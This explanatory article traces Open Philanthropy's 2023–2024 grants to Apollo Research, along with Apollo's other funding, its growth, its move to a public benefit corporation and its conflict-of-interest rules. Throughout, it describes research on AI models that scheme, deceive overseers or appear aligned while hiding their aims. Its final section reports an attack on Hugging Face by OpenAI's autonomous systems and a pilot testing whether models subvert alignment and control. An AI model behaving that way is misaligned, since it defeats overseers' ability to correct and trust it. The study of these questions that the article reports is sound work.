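# Open Philanthropy's grants to Apollo Research, 2023–2024

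## The two grants and what the public record says about them

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organization, recommended two grants to Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The first, in June 2023, was for $1,535,480, and the second, in May 2024, was for $2,178,700, for a total of $3,714,180. Apollo was only weeks old at the time of the first grant. It now evaluates models before release for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive and co-founder. It also works with them on scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities.

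Both grants funded Apollo Research as a whole, so nobody can trace a particular test or paper to the grant money. The evidence for what the money made possible is indirect, and Open Philanthropy's records are the natural place to start.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but Good Ventures remained its main funder. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the organization worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

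The grants are called "recommended" because Open Philanthropy's staff investigated them and advised making them, but someone else paid. Good Ventures lists both Apollo grants as its own in its *Apollo Research* (2023) and *Apollo Research* (2024), with the same amounts as Open Philanthropy and nearly the same wording.

It is less clear how independently Good Ventures made its decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, discussed this with a commenter in his online forum thread, *lukeprog's quick takes*. The commenter wrote that Good Ventures had historically rejected almost none of the grants referred to it, and proposed dropping the phrase "OP is funding" because the relationship had since changed. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase, but not with everything else in the comment. If the commenter was right about the history, Open Philanthropy's staff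 in practice decided at least the first grant to Apollo.

These were small grants for Open Philanthropy. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Berger (2024), put its annual giving at over $750 million. The first Apollo grant was about 0.2% of that.

### Apollo at its launch

Marius Hobbhahn announced Apollo Research on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 May 2023. Until then he had been a doctoral student in machine learning in Tübingen, with a part-time job at the research group Epoch. The announcement described a starting team of eight, though at most seven were at work on the first day. The list of names includes Jérémy Scheurer, who was due to join a few months later, and Beren Millidge, marked as having left for another opportunity. That autumn a journalist for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* met Hobbhahn at a co-working space in Whitechapel, east London,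 which Apollo shared with other AI safety teams.

Apollo's founders had not yet decided between a nonprofit and a limited for-profit form (it later became a company). Rethink Priorities acted as Apollo's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. Apollo told donors to give to Rethink Priorities and earmark the gift for Apollo, which would receive all of it. The founders meant to leave this arrangement after six to twelve months. Both funders list only Apollo as the grantee, so their records do not show which legal body received the money.

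The plan centered on strategic deception, in which a model systematically misleads someone to reach a goal. Apollo worried most about a model that appears aligned with what its developers want but isn't, and hides this from the people overseeing it. The founders thought such deception was a crucial step in many routes to catastrophe, and that many possible remedies depended on detecting it first. With a good detector, researchers could test more safely whether training methods worked, lawmakers would have a concrete failure to examine, and an AI company could check whether a model was deceiving it before releasing the model.

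On these grounds, Apollo called detection "the most important and tractable step". The announcement supports "important" better than "tractable". In it, Apollo conceded that interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, was not ready for use on state-of-the-art models. Apollo also expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test that looked only at behavior.

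Those two weaknesses explain why the research had two arms. One was to build behavioral evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo proposed to split deception into parts it could test separately. Researchers might test whether a model has goals, whether it can reason about how to achieve them, and whether it understands its own situation. Apollo compared this to finding that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. It proposed the split partly for safety, since the narrower abilities are less dangerous to study, but it did not rule out testing for deception directly under careful controls.

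The other arm was interpretability, where Apollo was developing a new unsupervised method and continuing its work on superposition, the tendency of a neural network to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Early experiments looked promising, but Apollo said it was too soon to know whether the methods would hold up or scale to larger models. It planned to expand the experiments quickly and drop whatever failed. Apollo also wanted to test interpretability tools, for instance by checking whether they could find a backdoor in a network. It planned to eventually merge the two arms into one suite.

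Apollo contrasted this "narrow and deep" approach with that of ARC Evals, an older evaluation group that examined a wider range of dangerous abilities, mostly by studying models' behavior.

The founders hoped to use the suite to audit AI companies' models as outsiders. A proper audit would need "white box" access, which lets auditors see a model's internals as well as its answers, and the companies would have to grant it. If none did, the research could still be useful to academics and other labs. Apollo promised that if it gained access and found its own tools inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against developing potentially dangerous models. It did not claim that this work alone would make advanced AI safe. Good auditing would give researchers more than one attempt at the alignment problem, but someone would still have to solve it.

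Apollo said it had enough "starter funding" to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It thought it could use another $4–6 million beyond its existing funding, and raised that estimate to $7–10 million on 4 June after revising its hiring plans.

### Was the first grant the "starter funding"?

Open Philanthropy's first grant exceeded the stated funding gap by about $135,000, but the dates don't settle whether it filled that gap. The announcement came out on 30 May and the award date is June, so the grant may have been new money. But a funder can promise a grant weeks before the award date, so Apollo may already have been counting this one when it mentioned starter funding.

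The best further evidence is a reply that Apollo Research posted soon after its launch on Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. Apollo wrote that it had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and at most roughly $700,000 from all other funders, enough to fund its team at the time for about a year.

These figures fit either explanation. If the other funders' money was the starter funding, adding the $1.4 million gap gives a first-year budget of about $2.1 million, close to what Apollo then held. That favors a grant that came on top of the starter funding. But Apollo budgeted $200,000 per person per year, so Open Philanthropy's money alone would nearly have paid for the eight people on the list, and the $1.4 million would have been for new hires. Apollo's behavior after the grant fits this second explanation fairly well. In May it had said it would hire once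 the gap was closed, and in its Manifund reply it still lacked the money to hire as many people as it wanted and was seeking funding for three positions that no other funder had covered. By 4 August it was advertising for engineers and scientists in both research arms, though other donations may have helped.

It is still unclear whether the grant added to Apollo's starter funding or provided all or most of it. If it was additional, it supported an existing team through its first year. Otherwise, Apollo may have needed the grant to open at all.

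### The two database entries

Open Philanthropy published a few sentences about each grant. The first entry, *Apollo Research* (2023), states that the money is for "startup costs". It describes Apollo as a new organization that will study ways to judge a model's safety and alignment, focusing on "interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive", and that also plans to research AI governance.

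In the second entry, Open Philanthropy gives the purpose as general support, which a grantee may spend on any part of its work. It now describes Apollo, in the present tense, as an organization that "develops evaluations" and gives its focus as "capability evaluations, interpretability research, and governance". Capability evaluations test what a model can do, which is broader than whether it deceives. They are listed first, interpretability has moved down to second, governance is now part of the focus instead of a plan, and the description no longer mentions deception.

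The differences between the two grant descriptions may reflect a change of strategy at Apollo or Open Philanthropy, but a different staff member summarizing the same organization a year later could also have produced them. A change in the description of a general support grant also doesn't limit how the grantee spends it.

Neither entry gives the reasons for the grant, the period it was meant to cover, any conditions, the staff member responsible, or a later assessment of how it went. The awards are eleven months apart, but without knowing how long each was meant to last, readers cannot calculate a yearly rate of support or tell whether the second began as the first ran out.

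Open Philanthropy used to disclose much more. In its early years, it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, a practice that, Coefficient Giving wrote in 2025, "didn't scale well" as the organization grew. Its staff may well have written more about Apollo than it has published. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, grantmaking staff make and track predictions about the core outcomes of grants they approve. Any such predictions about Apollo would be the best evidence of what the funder expected from the grants, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any.

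### What Open Philanthropy wrote about its AI safety grants

The most relevant comment by Open Philanthropy's staff on AI safety funding in general during these years was a reply to a post by Apollo's director, Hobbhahn. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, published in September 2023, urged more people to found research groups. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical AI safety grants, replied that anyone who took this advice would not necessarily find it easy to get funding. Cotra wrote that seeding new organizations often led to complications, especially with younger and less experienced founders, and that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for it than for funding the same person's training or career change. Cotra also said that she was very uncertain about such grants and had not had time to form a clear policy on them.

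Cotra wrote that a large technical grant, such as one to a new research organization, would fall to her. Apollo had received such a grant three months earlier, so she is the most likely person to have handled it, but no public record confirms this and her reply doesn't mention the grant. Her comment is equally consistent with Apollo having met an unusually high standard and with an overstretched grantmaker having made a judgment call without a settled policy.

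A month later, in *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. Apollo's first grant would be about 6% of the 2023 figure. Cotra thought the total could easily double with more staff.

The second grant came in a different setting. Around the turn of the year, Open Philanthropy told newsletter readers that "surprisingly rapid progress" in large language models had led it to invite proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI agents. It later spent roughly $25 million on such projects. An outside tally from October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, put 68% of that year's technical safety money into evaluations and benchmarks. The tally is rough because its author sorted most grants by name alone, and a name like "General Support"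 reveals little about a grant's purpose. Its 2022 total is also more than double Cotra's, so the two must have defined the field differently. Still, the 68% share is high enough that the tilt toward evaluations would remain even if a good deal of the money were misclassified.

Apollo, an evaluations group, got its second grant in a year when Open Philanthropy was putting most of its technical safety money into evaluations. The timing suggests a reason for the grant but doesn't establish one. Open Philanthropy did not link the grant to the call for benchmarks, and the money was for general support, not for building a benchmark. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy judged that it had been too slow to expand technical safety funding, and blamed trouble with senior hiring and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. It did not say whether Apollo was among the disappointments. It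 is also harder to guess who was responsible for this grant, since Cotra moved to other work during 2024 and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late in the year.

No third grant to Apollo is publicly known. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's database entry for the first grant still linked only to the second as another grant to Apollo, but that list of related grants was short and may have been incomplete. The database also generally left out money that Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. Since Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it has shown featured grants for each of its funds instead of one central database. A later grant to Apollo, particularly one from another donor, could therefore exist without appearing in any public list.

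## Apollo's other funders and Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy was Apollo's largest known funder, supplying about 72% of the philanthropic money that public records from the period tie to a named source. Most of the rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a related program, Lightspeed Grants. Donors on Manifund gave a smaller amount.

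| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| From July 2023 | Donors on Manifund | $339,409 |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, on SFF's main list | $643,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants (first payment) | $239,500 |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| Second half of 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $251,000 |
| Total | | $5,187,089 |

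The Manifund figure is the most reliable because it comes from a ledger of donations and withdrawals. Apollo withdrew a first batch of $310,249, nearly all of it from two donations of $200,000 and $100,000. Four smaller donations followed over roughly the next year and a half. The SFF figures are recommendations, and SFF warns that a few of its recommended grants may never go through.

In announcing its 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) split Tallinn's $643,000 into $490,000 through SFF itself, $115,331 through an affiliated company, and $37,669 from Lightspeed's second payment. SFF had already paid out the whole $490,000 as a "speculation grant", which goes to an applicant before the round is finished. This matches the roughly $500,000 in speculation grants that Apollo reported in July 2023, so adding that sum to the $643,000 would count the same money twice.

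Lightspeed's first payment to Apollo, $239,500, is missing from SFF's main list. The list also leaves out first payments to other grantees, including the research groups FAR AI and Palisade Research, so the omission is probably just bookkeeping.

### How SFF's recommenders set amounts

Tallinn relies on a panel of recommenders to divide the money. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. A program then takes the recommenders in turn, each time allocating some money to the applicant for whom that recommender's estimates show the next dollar doing the most good. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their estimates and run the program again. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

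SFF designed the process to favor applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are lukewarm. A grant is therefore good evidence that at least one recommender strongly supported Apollo, but weak evidence of the panel's average opinion.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks devoted to fairness and freedom. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes $224,000 of Apollo's $251,000 to the main track and nothing to the other two. The remaining $26,000 (figures are rounded) came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they objected to, but none disowned Apollo's.

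### Open Philanthropy's share

Open Philanthropy's two grants come to $3,714,180 of the $5,187,089 in the table, or about 72%. If we counted only SFF's main list for Tallinn's 2023 money, the total would fall to $4,947,589 and the share would rise to about 75%. That would leave out a payment SFF disclosed, so 72% is the better figure.

The second grant accounts for much of that dominance. Before it, Open Philanthropy had supplied only about 56% of the named money.

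Open Philanthropy's share of Apollo's total income was lower than 72%, because the table omits several kinds of income. In July 2023 Apollo mentioned a few small funders who had together given under $200,000, although some of that money may appear in the table under another name. Apollo Research (2024) counted seven philanthropic sources in its first annual report. Public lists identify only three, or five if Tallinn's three channels count separately.

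By December 2024, Apollo had more unnamed funders. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) refers to "numerous foundations and donors" without naming them or giving amounts. It also says that a large philanthropic donor had commissioned Apollo to design a program to support interpretability research. Apollo did not name the donor or disclose any fee.

Open Philanthropy would have supplied less than half of Apollo's income only if the unaccounted-for income exceeded about $2.2 million, one and a half times what all the other named funders gave together.

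Apollo's size offers a rough check on whether so much could be missing. It grew from seven staff to perhaps twenty by the end of 2024. At the $200,000 per person per year that Apollo budgeted in 2023, these staff would have cost nearly $4 million. Apollo also reported reserves of about nine months' spending, which would be another $3 million. An income of about $7 million would put Open Philanthropy's share at a little over half. This crude estimate suggests that 72% is well above the true share, which could be below half if salaries or computing costs were higher.

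### Contract income

Some of the missing money came from customers. By May 2024 Apollo had two commercial contracts. One was presumably with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, which had hired Apollo to develop evaluations for deception. Apollo did not identify the other. Before OpenAI launched its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, Apollo had looked for ways to misuse it. It had also advised an unnamed AI company on the part of its safety policy on deceptive models. Either job could have been the second contract.

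Seven months later, Apollo Research reported contract income from governments and leading AI companies. It had expanded its partnerships with the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo did not say which of these partnerships were paid. For example, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release but did not disclose whether OpenAI paid for the work.

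Apollo has not published the value of any of these contracts, and no UK government contract notice naming Apollo is publicly known. A notice could exist under the name of Rethink Priorities, Apollo's fiscal sponsor, which may have signed on its behalf. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a listing on a procurement website, names Rethink Priorities' UK company as the supplier on a £5 million contract with the institute. The listing does not connect that contract to Apollo, and Rethink Priorities sponsored other projects, including the research group Epoch AI.

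Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's procurement site, lists a smaller contract, worth £293,151, for less than three months of cyber-evaluation work at the institute in early 2024. There is no sign that Apollo did this work, but the contract gives some idea of scale. If Apollo's own contract was worth a similar amount, about $370,000, it alone would reduce Open Philanthropy's share from 72% to about 67%.

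### The argument on Manifund

The fullest public argument about whether to fund Apollo took place on Manifund in July 2023. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who decide which grants to make. Three of them, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, coordinated a $310,000 grant to Apollo, Manifund's largest up to then. Hume and Hubinger worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models Apollo would later test, but the money they granted came from their Manifund budgets, not from Anthropic.

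Hume's case rested largely on the founders, Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, whom Hume had met and trusted to run Apollo well. Hume also wrote that their published work had "significantly contributed" to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, a way of breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. As an Anthropic employee, Hume was well placed to judge that contribution, but it is evidence of the founders' skill at interpretability and little evidence of their ability to build evaluations.

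Hume had other reasons as well. Hume thought that evaluations of alignment and dangerous capabilities needed more people, that outsiders could make progress on Apollo's research areas without a major lab's resources or huge amounts of computing power, and that a London office could hire talented people who would struggle to get a US visa.

Other participants had reservations, which Apollo answered in comments on Manifund. One was that Apollo cost more per person than independent researchers. Apollo agreed, but pointed out that its $200,000 per person covered computing, office space, pensions, insurance, travel and visas as well as salary. It wrote that many technical jobs at safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area had starting salaries above that. It also noted that Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later.

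This reply shows that Apollo was cheap for a lab, but not that a lab produces more per dollar than independent researchers, which a donor choosing between them would need to know. Apollo also didn't intend to keep its costs this low. It estimated that its salaries were between a half and a tenth of those at the leading AI companies, and it wanted to raise them to attract and keep experienced people.

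Another worry was that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second, and expected to have 15–30 people by June 2024 if it got the funding. It agreed that caution was generally good advice but thought growing too slowly was the greater risk in its case. Many of its staff had worked together before, several had managed people, and strong candidates were looking for work. It could pause after any round of hiring, whereas a new round would take about three months from advertisement to start date. It also expected that new evaluation groups would appear that did not care about catastrophic risks, and it wanted there to be several leading groups that did.

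Apollo Research's main argument for growth was that its research was limited only by the number of experiments it could run. It wrote that it would not have tried to expand if it had been short of ideas. The first year gave some reason to doubt this, since Apollo admitted in its annual report that it had moved an interpretability project to large models before it understood the small ones well enough. More staff could have run more experiments but would not necessarily have prevented that mistake.

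Some participants also feared that Apollo might help make AI more capable. Apollo replied that it trained no models, so becoming a company that advanced AI would take a lot of effort. It also had a policy of withholding research that seemed likely to speed up AI development. The fact that Apollo trained no models makes a deliberate change of direction less likely, but it could still help by accident, since research on how models work can also help people improve them. The policy addresses that risk more directly, and Apollo followed it by keeping its interpretability work private for six months. It later found that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and was unsure whether the secrecy had been the right decision.

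### Whether funders waited for one another

Apollo wrote in the same discussion that enthusiasm about the organization had led several funders to assume that someone else had already covered its whole funding gap, or to plan to give less because they expected others to give more.

If some of those funders were counting on Open Philanthropy, they might have given more had it declined. Part of the first grant would then have replaced their money, so the grant would have added less than $1.5 million to what Apollo could spend. SFF openly made this sort of adjustment in 2023, when it waited for Lightspeed's decisions before setting its own amounts so that it would not overfund groups that had applied to both. Its recommenders may have made a similar allowance for Open Philanthropy's grant, although SFF has not said so.

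But when every funder is waiting for another to act, a large early grant may also let an organization start or hire months earlier than it otherwise could. Apollo did not identify the funders who held back or say what they knew about Open Philanthropy's plans, so its comment is not enough to determine which effect was larger.

Apollo still could not fund three positions that July, which suggests that other funders would not quickly have replaced the whole grant. In December 2024, after the second grant, Apollo was still looking for philanthropists who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on the search. Open Philanthropy had apparently not made the kind of long-term commitment Apollo wanted.

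### Support for Hobbhahn before Apollo

Hobbhahn had received philanthropic support before founding Apollo. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, awarded him $30,103 in February 2022 for research on AI safety. The fund's report on its grants from the start of 2022, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also lists $50,000 awarded to him in May 2022 for a pilot program to approach promising people and encourage them to move into AI safety sooner.

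The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, run by the same grantmaking team, describes the $30,103 as a nine-month stipend for independent research alongside Hobbhahn's doctorate. It dates the award to July 2022, which may be when the money was paid, and lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes. The stipend may well have helped Hobbhahn establish himself in the field, but the sequence of events doesn't show that Apollo depended on it.

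The table omits both awards because they supported Hobbhahn before Apollo existed. Both are indirectly linked to Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. Open Philanthropy was therefore probably helping to support his work more than a year before it funded Apollo.

### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Apollo received another grant in 2025, after the period of Open Philanthropy's support. It was one of 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn and several foundations. The forum did not publish Apollo's share. Unlike Open Philanthropy's grants, this one was for a named project, to build monitors that look for scheming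 in AI agents without access to the models' internal workings.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no grant to Apollo in 2025. SFF named Tallinn as the funder when it invited applications for its 2026 round, but its results also include money from Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures. They list $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz for Apollo Research PBC, the company Apollo had become, to support its work on scheming and governance.

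About 97% of the 2026 money came from Moskovitz, one of the donors behind Open Philanthropy's two grants. SFF does not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving in connection with his contribution, so it cannot be counted as a third grant from Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. The contribution was also only about a seventh the size of the 2024 grant.

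## What Apollo reports about its staff, spending and legal form

According to its one-year and 18-month reports, Apollo grew from seven full-time staff to fifteen in its first year and had hired five more by December 2024. Apollo asks for more funding in both reports, so it had a reason to present itself well, and neither includes audited accounts. The reports are still informative, partly because Apollo admits several mistakes in them.

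### Staff, budget and reserves

Apollo Research reported that its staff grew from 7 to 15 in about eight months, a pace it called ambitious. New employees could usually contribute to its main projects within a week or two. Fifteen was the bottom of the range Apollo had forecast in July 2023.

Open Philanthropy awarded its second grant in the month the one-year report came out, so the grant probably paid for few of these hires. The first grant and the other early donations must have paid for most of the growth, although an early promise of the second grant could have made Apollo more confident about hiring.

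In the next six months Apollo hired five more full-time staff. It reported that its first-choice candidate accepted every time and that applicants were becoming more senior. It did not say whether anyone had left, so it may have had fewer than twenty staff at the end of 2024.

Apollo's spending stayed within 2% of its budget in the two full quarters before the one-year report, and within 3% in each of the first three quarters of 2024. This suggests Apollo could predict its costs well, which is easier for an organization that spends heavily on salaries. Neither report gives the budget itself, so these percentages don't show how much Apollo spent.

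Apollo aimed to keep enough money to operate for at least six months without new income. In the second half of 2024, this runway averaged nine months. Apollo had written on Manifund in 2023 that it wanted more than ten months, which would make planning easier and help it hire experienced people, who are often reluctant to join an organization that could soon run out of money.

Apollo's rule of keeping a six-month reserve adds to the cost of hiring. At its 2023 budget of $200,000 per person per year, the reserve would be $700,000 for seven people and $1.5 million for fifteen. To grow by that much and still follow the rule, Apollo would have needed to set aside about $800,000 more.

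### How much work the grants could buy

At the same $200,000 per person-year, Open Philanthropy's first grant would pay for about 7.7 person-years of work, enough to employ eight people for eleven and a half months.

The second grant would pay for about 10.9 person-years. It was 42% larger than the first, but Apollo had about twice as many people by then. The grant would have lasted less than nine months with a staff of 15, or six and a half months with a staff of 20.

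These numbers don't show how Apollo actually spent the money. The $200,000 was a planning figure from Apollo's first weeks, and Apollo wanted to raise salaries. If the cost had risen to $250,000 by 2024, the second grant would have covered 15 people for only seven months. Computing costs also vary from project to project. Open Philanthropy's money was for the whole organization, so Apollo could have added some of it to its reserve and paid salaries with other donors' money.

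Apollo had to keep raising money because, in this example, even a grant of more than $2 million could not support the team for a year.

### Problems that remained

Fundraising took Apollo's leaders much more time than they had expected, so they did less research. Apollo also lost candidates to industry because it could not make offers quickly enough, guarantee the money or match the salaries. In 2023 it had put the pay of a software engineer at Anthropic's London office at £250,000 to £420,000 before equity. Even the bottom of that range was more than Apollo budgeted for one person's total costs.

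By December 2024 recruitment had improved, but Apollo described fundraising as the one challenge from the previous report that it had been unable to resolve. It said fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from its leaders' technical work and management. Open Philanthropy's two grants had let Apollo hire, but without the recurring commitments it was seeking, its leaders could not count on the same income the following year.

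Apollo was also looking for a large funder for its interpretability work. It argued that most interpretability research follows the same directions as research at the leading AI companies, and that the field needed an organization outside those companies to improve the methods and look for flaws in them. It is unclear whether Apollo found one. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) has sections on scheming, monitoring and governance, but none on interpretability, which was one of the two research arms Apollo started with.

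More money would not have fixed some of Apollo's other problems. Apollo consulted experts only informally for its first nine months, and it later called this a mistake because official advisers would have given it better and more detailed feedback. By April 2024 it had appointed Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo as official advisers. Apollo also kept its interpretability research secret for six of its first nine months.

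Outside criticism might have helped, because two of Apollo's projects were too ambitious. In one, Apollo tried to invent a new interpretability framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months. The parts were hard to check separately, so Apollo took longer than expected to find out whether the project was working.

The other project involved a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Apollo wanted to show the entire process by which a model could become deceptive when trainers reward it only for results. This was much more work than Apollo had expected, and Apollo narrowed the project to a small part of the original question.

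In December 2024 Apollo reported that it had started sharing work earlier, had narrowed its projects and was holding regular calls with its advisers. It said the earlier sharing and the calls had been helpful.

### From sponsored project to company

Eighteen months after its launch, Apollo was still fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, though it had meant to leave within a year. In the last quarter of 2024, the new Apollo Research AI Foundation gained nonprofit status in the United States, and Apollo expected to leave its sponsor the following quarter. It hoped leaving would give it autonomy, save money and allow governance suited to its needs.

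In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. This implies that at least part of Apollo had stayed with its sponsor throughout 2025. The planned move to the foundation may have stalled or included only some of Apollo's work, but Apollo did not explain what had happened. It referred to "the non-profit entity" without naming it, so it is unclear whether it meant the foundation or the project at Rethink Priorities.

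Apollo gave two main reasons for becoming a company. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also believed that safety research and tools were far behind what advanced AI required, and that a company could more easily reach the necessary scale. It expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape that market.

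Apollo's founders had left open in 2023 whether it would remain a nonprofit, so the conversion did not break a promise to do so. Apollo says it told the foundations it dealt with that it might become a public benefit corporation. Open Philanthropy's brief database entries do not mention the possibility.

Apollo's difficulty in finding long-term donors also makes its case for changing its legal form more plausible, although Apollo did not cite this difficulty as a reason. It raised the new investment to develop products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. The investment did not directly replace grants, since Apollo still expected philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

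The investment firm 50Y led this seed round (a young company's first major sale of shares). The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it needed, but did not say how much it raised.

#### What happened to the nonprofit's assets

Donors had paid for much of the work the company would build on. If the company had taken that work for free, its shareholders would have profited from charitable gifts. So Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

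This is a reasonable safeguard, but Apollo did not disclose the price, the firm or what the company bought. It is unclear whether the valuation took into account Apollo's staff and its relationships with AI companies, which may have been worth more than its software and unpublished research.

The future of the nonprofit was still undecided in January 2026. Apollo wanted it to spend its remaining funds in line with its mission, for example on the science of scheming or on building the field of evaluations. Apollo did not say how much was left. Some of the money could have come from Open Philanthropy, but the 2024 grant was small enough that Apollo had probably spent an equivalent sum long before then.

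#### Protecting the mission

Apollo reserved two seats on the company's board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. At the time of the announcement, the board had three seats, including one for a mission director. The second mission seat would be added when the board grew to six.

Mission directors would hold a third of the votes at either board size, so the other directors could outvote them unless some decisions required the mission directors' consent. Apollo did not mention such a requirement or say who could appoint and remove the mission directors, but it was still working on further safeguards.

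The first mission director was Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been one of Apollo's three official advisers in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore knew the organization well, but was less of an outsider than someone with no previous connection to it.

These safeguards exist because commercial incentives could distort Apollo's work in either direction. A company that sells monitoring tools benefits when customers believe AI agents are dangerous, but one that relies on AI developers for contracts and access has a reason not to offend them. Apollo faced milder versions of both pressures as a nonprofit, since it already had commercial contracts and donors were more likely to give if they were worried about AI. It now also has shareholders, who may expect a return.

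Apollo's commercial side has grown quickly. Its monitoring product, Watcher, can block an AI coding agent's undesirable actions as they happen or analyze them afterwards. In December 2026, Apollo stated on its home page that Watcher was processing trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) every month. The page also carries endorsements of Apollo's scheming research from two leaders of OpenAI, whose models Apollo evaluates.

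The first priority in Apollo's scheming research is now to understand whether and how scheming will arise in future models, which Apollo thinks tests of current models cannot show. Evaluations have become the second priority, though Apollo still considers them central to this work. There is no sign that the change resulted from the conversion. Because of the change, Open Philanthropy's 2024 description of Apollo, which began with evaluations, no longer fits as well.

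### Rules on conflicts of interest

Two months before the conversion, Apollo published four rules in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025):

- It does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it does not accept grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organization must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
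- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo generally asks to be paid the market rate for evaluations. It argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that this should remain the norm until the field develops other mechanisms.

The rules prevent a company from paying Apollo more for a favorable result, but a company that dislikes a result can still hire someone else next time, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

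The ban on grants also allows indirect funding. In 2025, Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which is backed partly by companies that Apollo evaluates, though a pooled fund gives each company less influence than a direct grant would. It is also unclear how Apollo would handle an investor who owned shares in both Apollo and an AI developer. Apollo published only some details of its policy, so other rules may cover these cases.

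### The pilot inside OpenAI

Apollo's independence now faces a practical test at OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He made the promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Apollo had been calling for something similar in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company is already using internally. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026),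 Apollo warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo as one of four organizations that would work inside the company, along with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors. Specifically, they would examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

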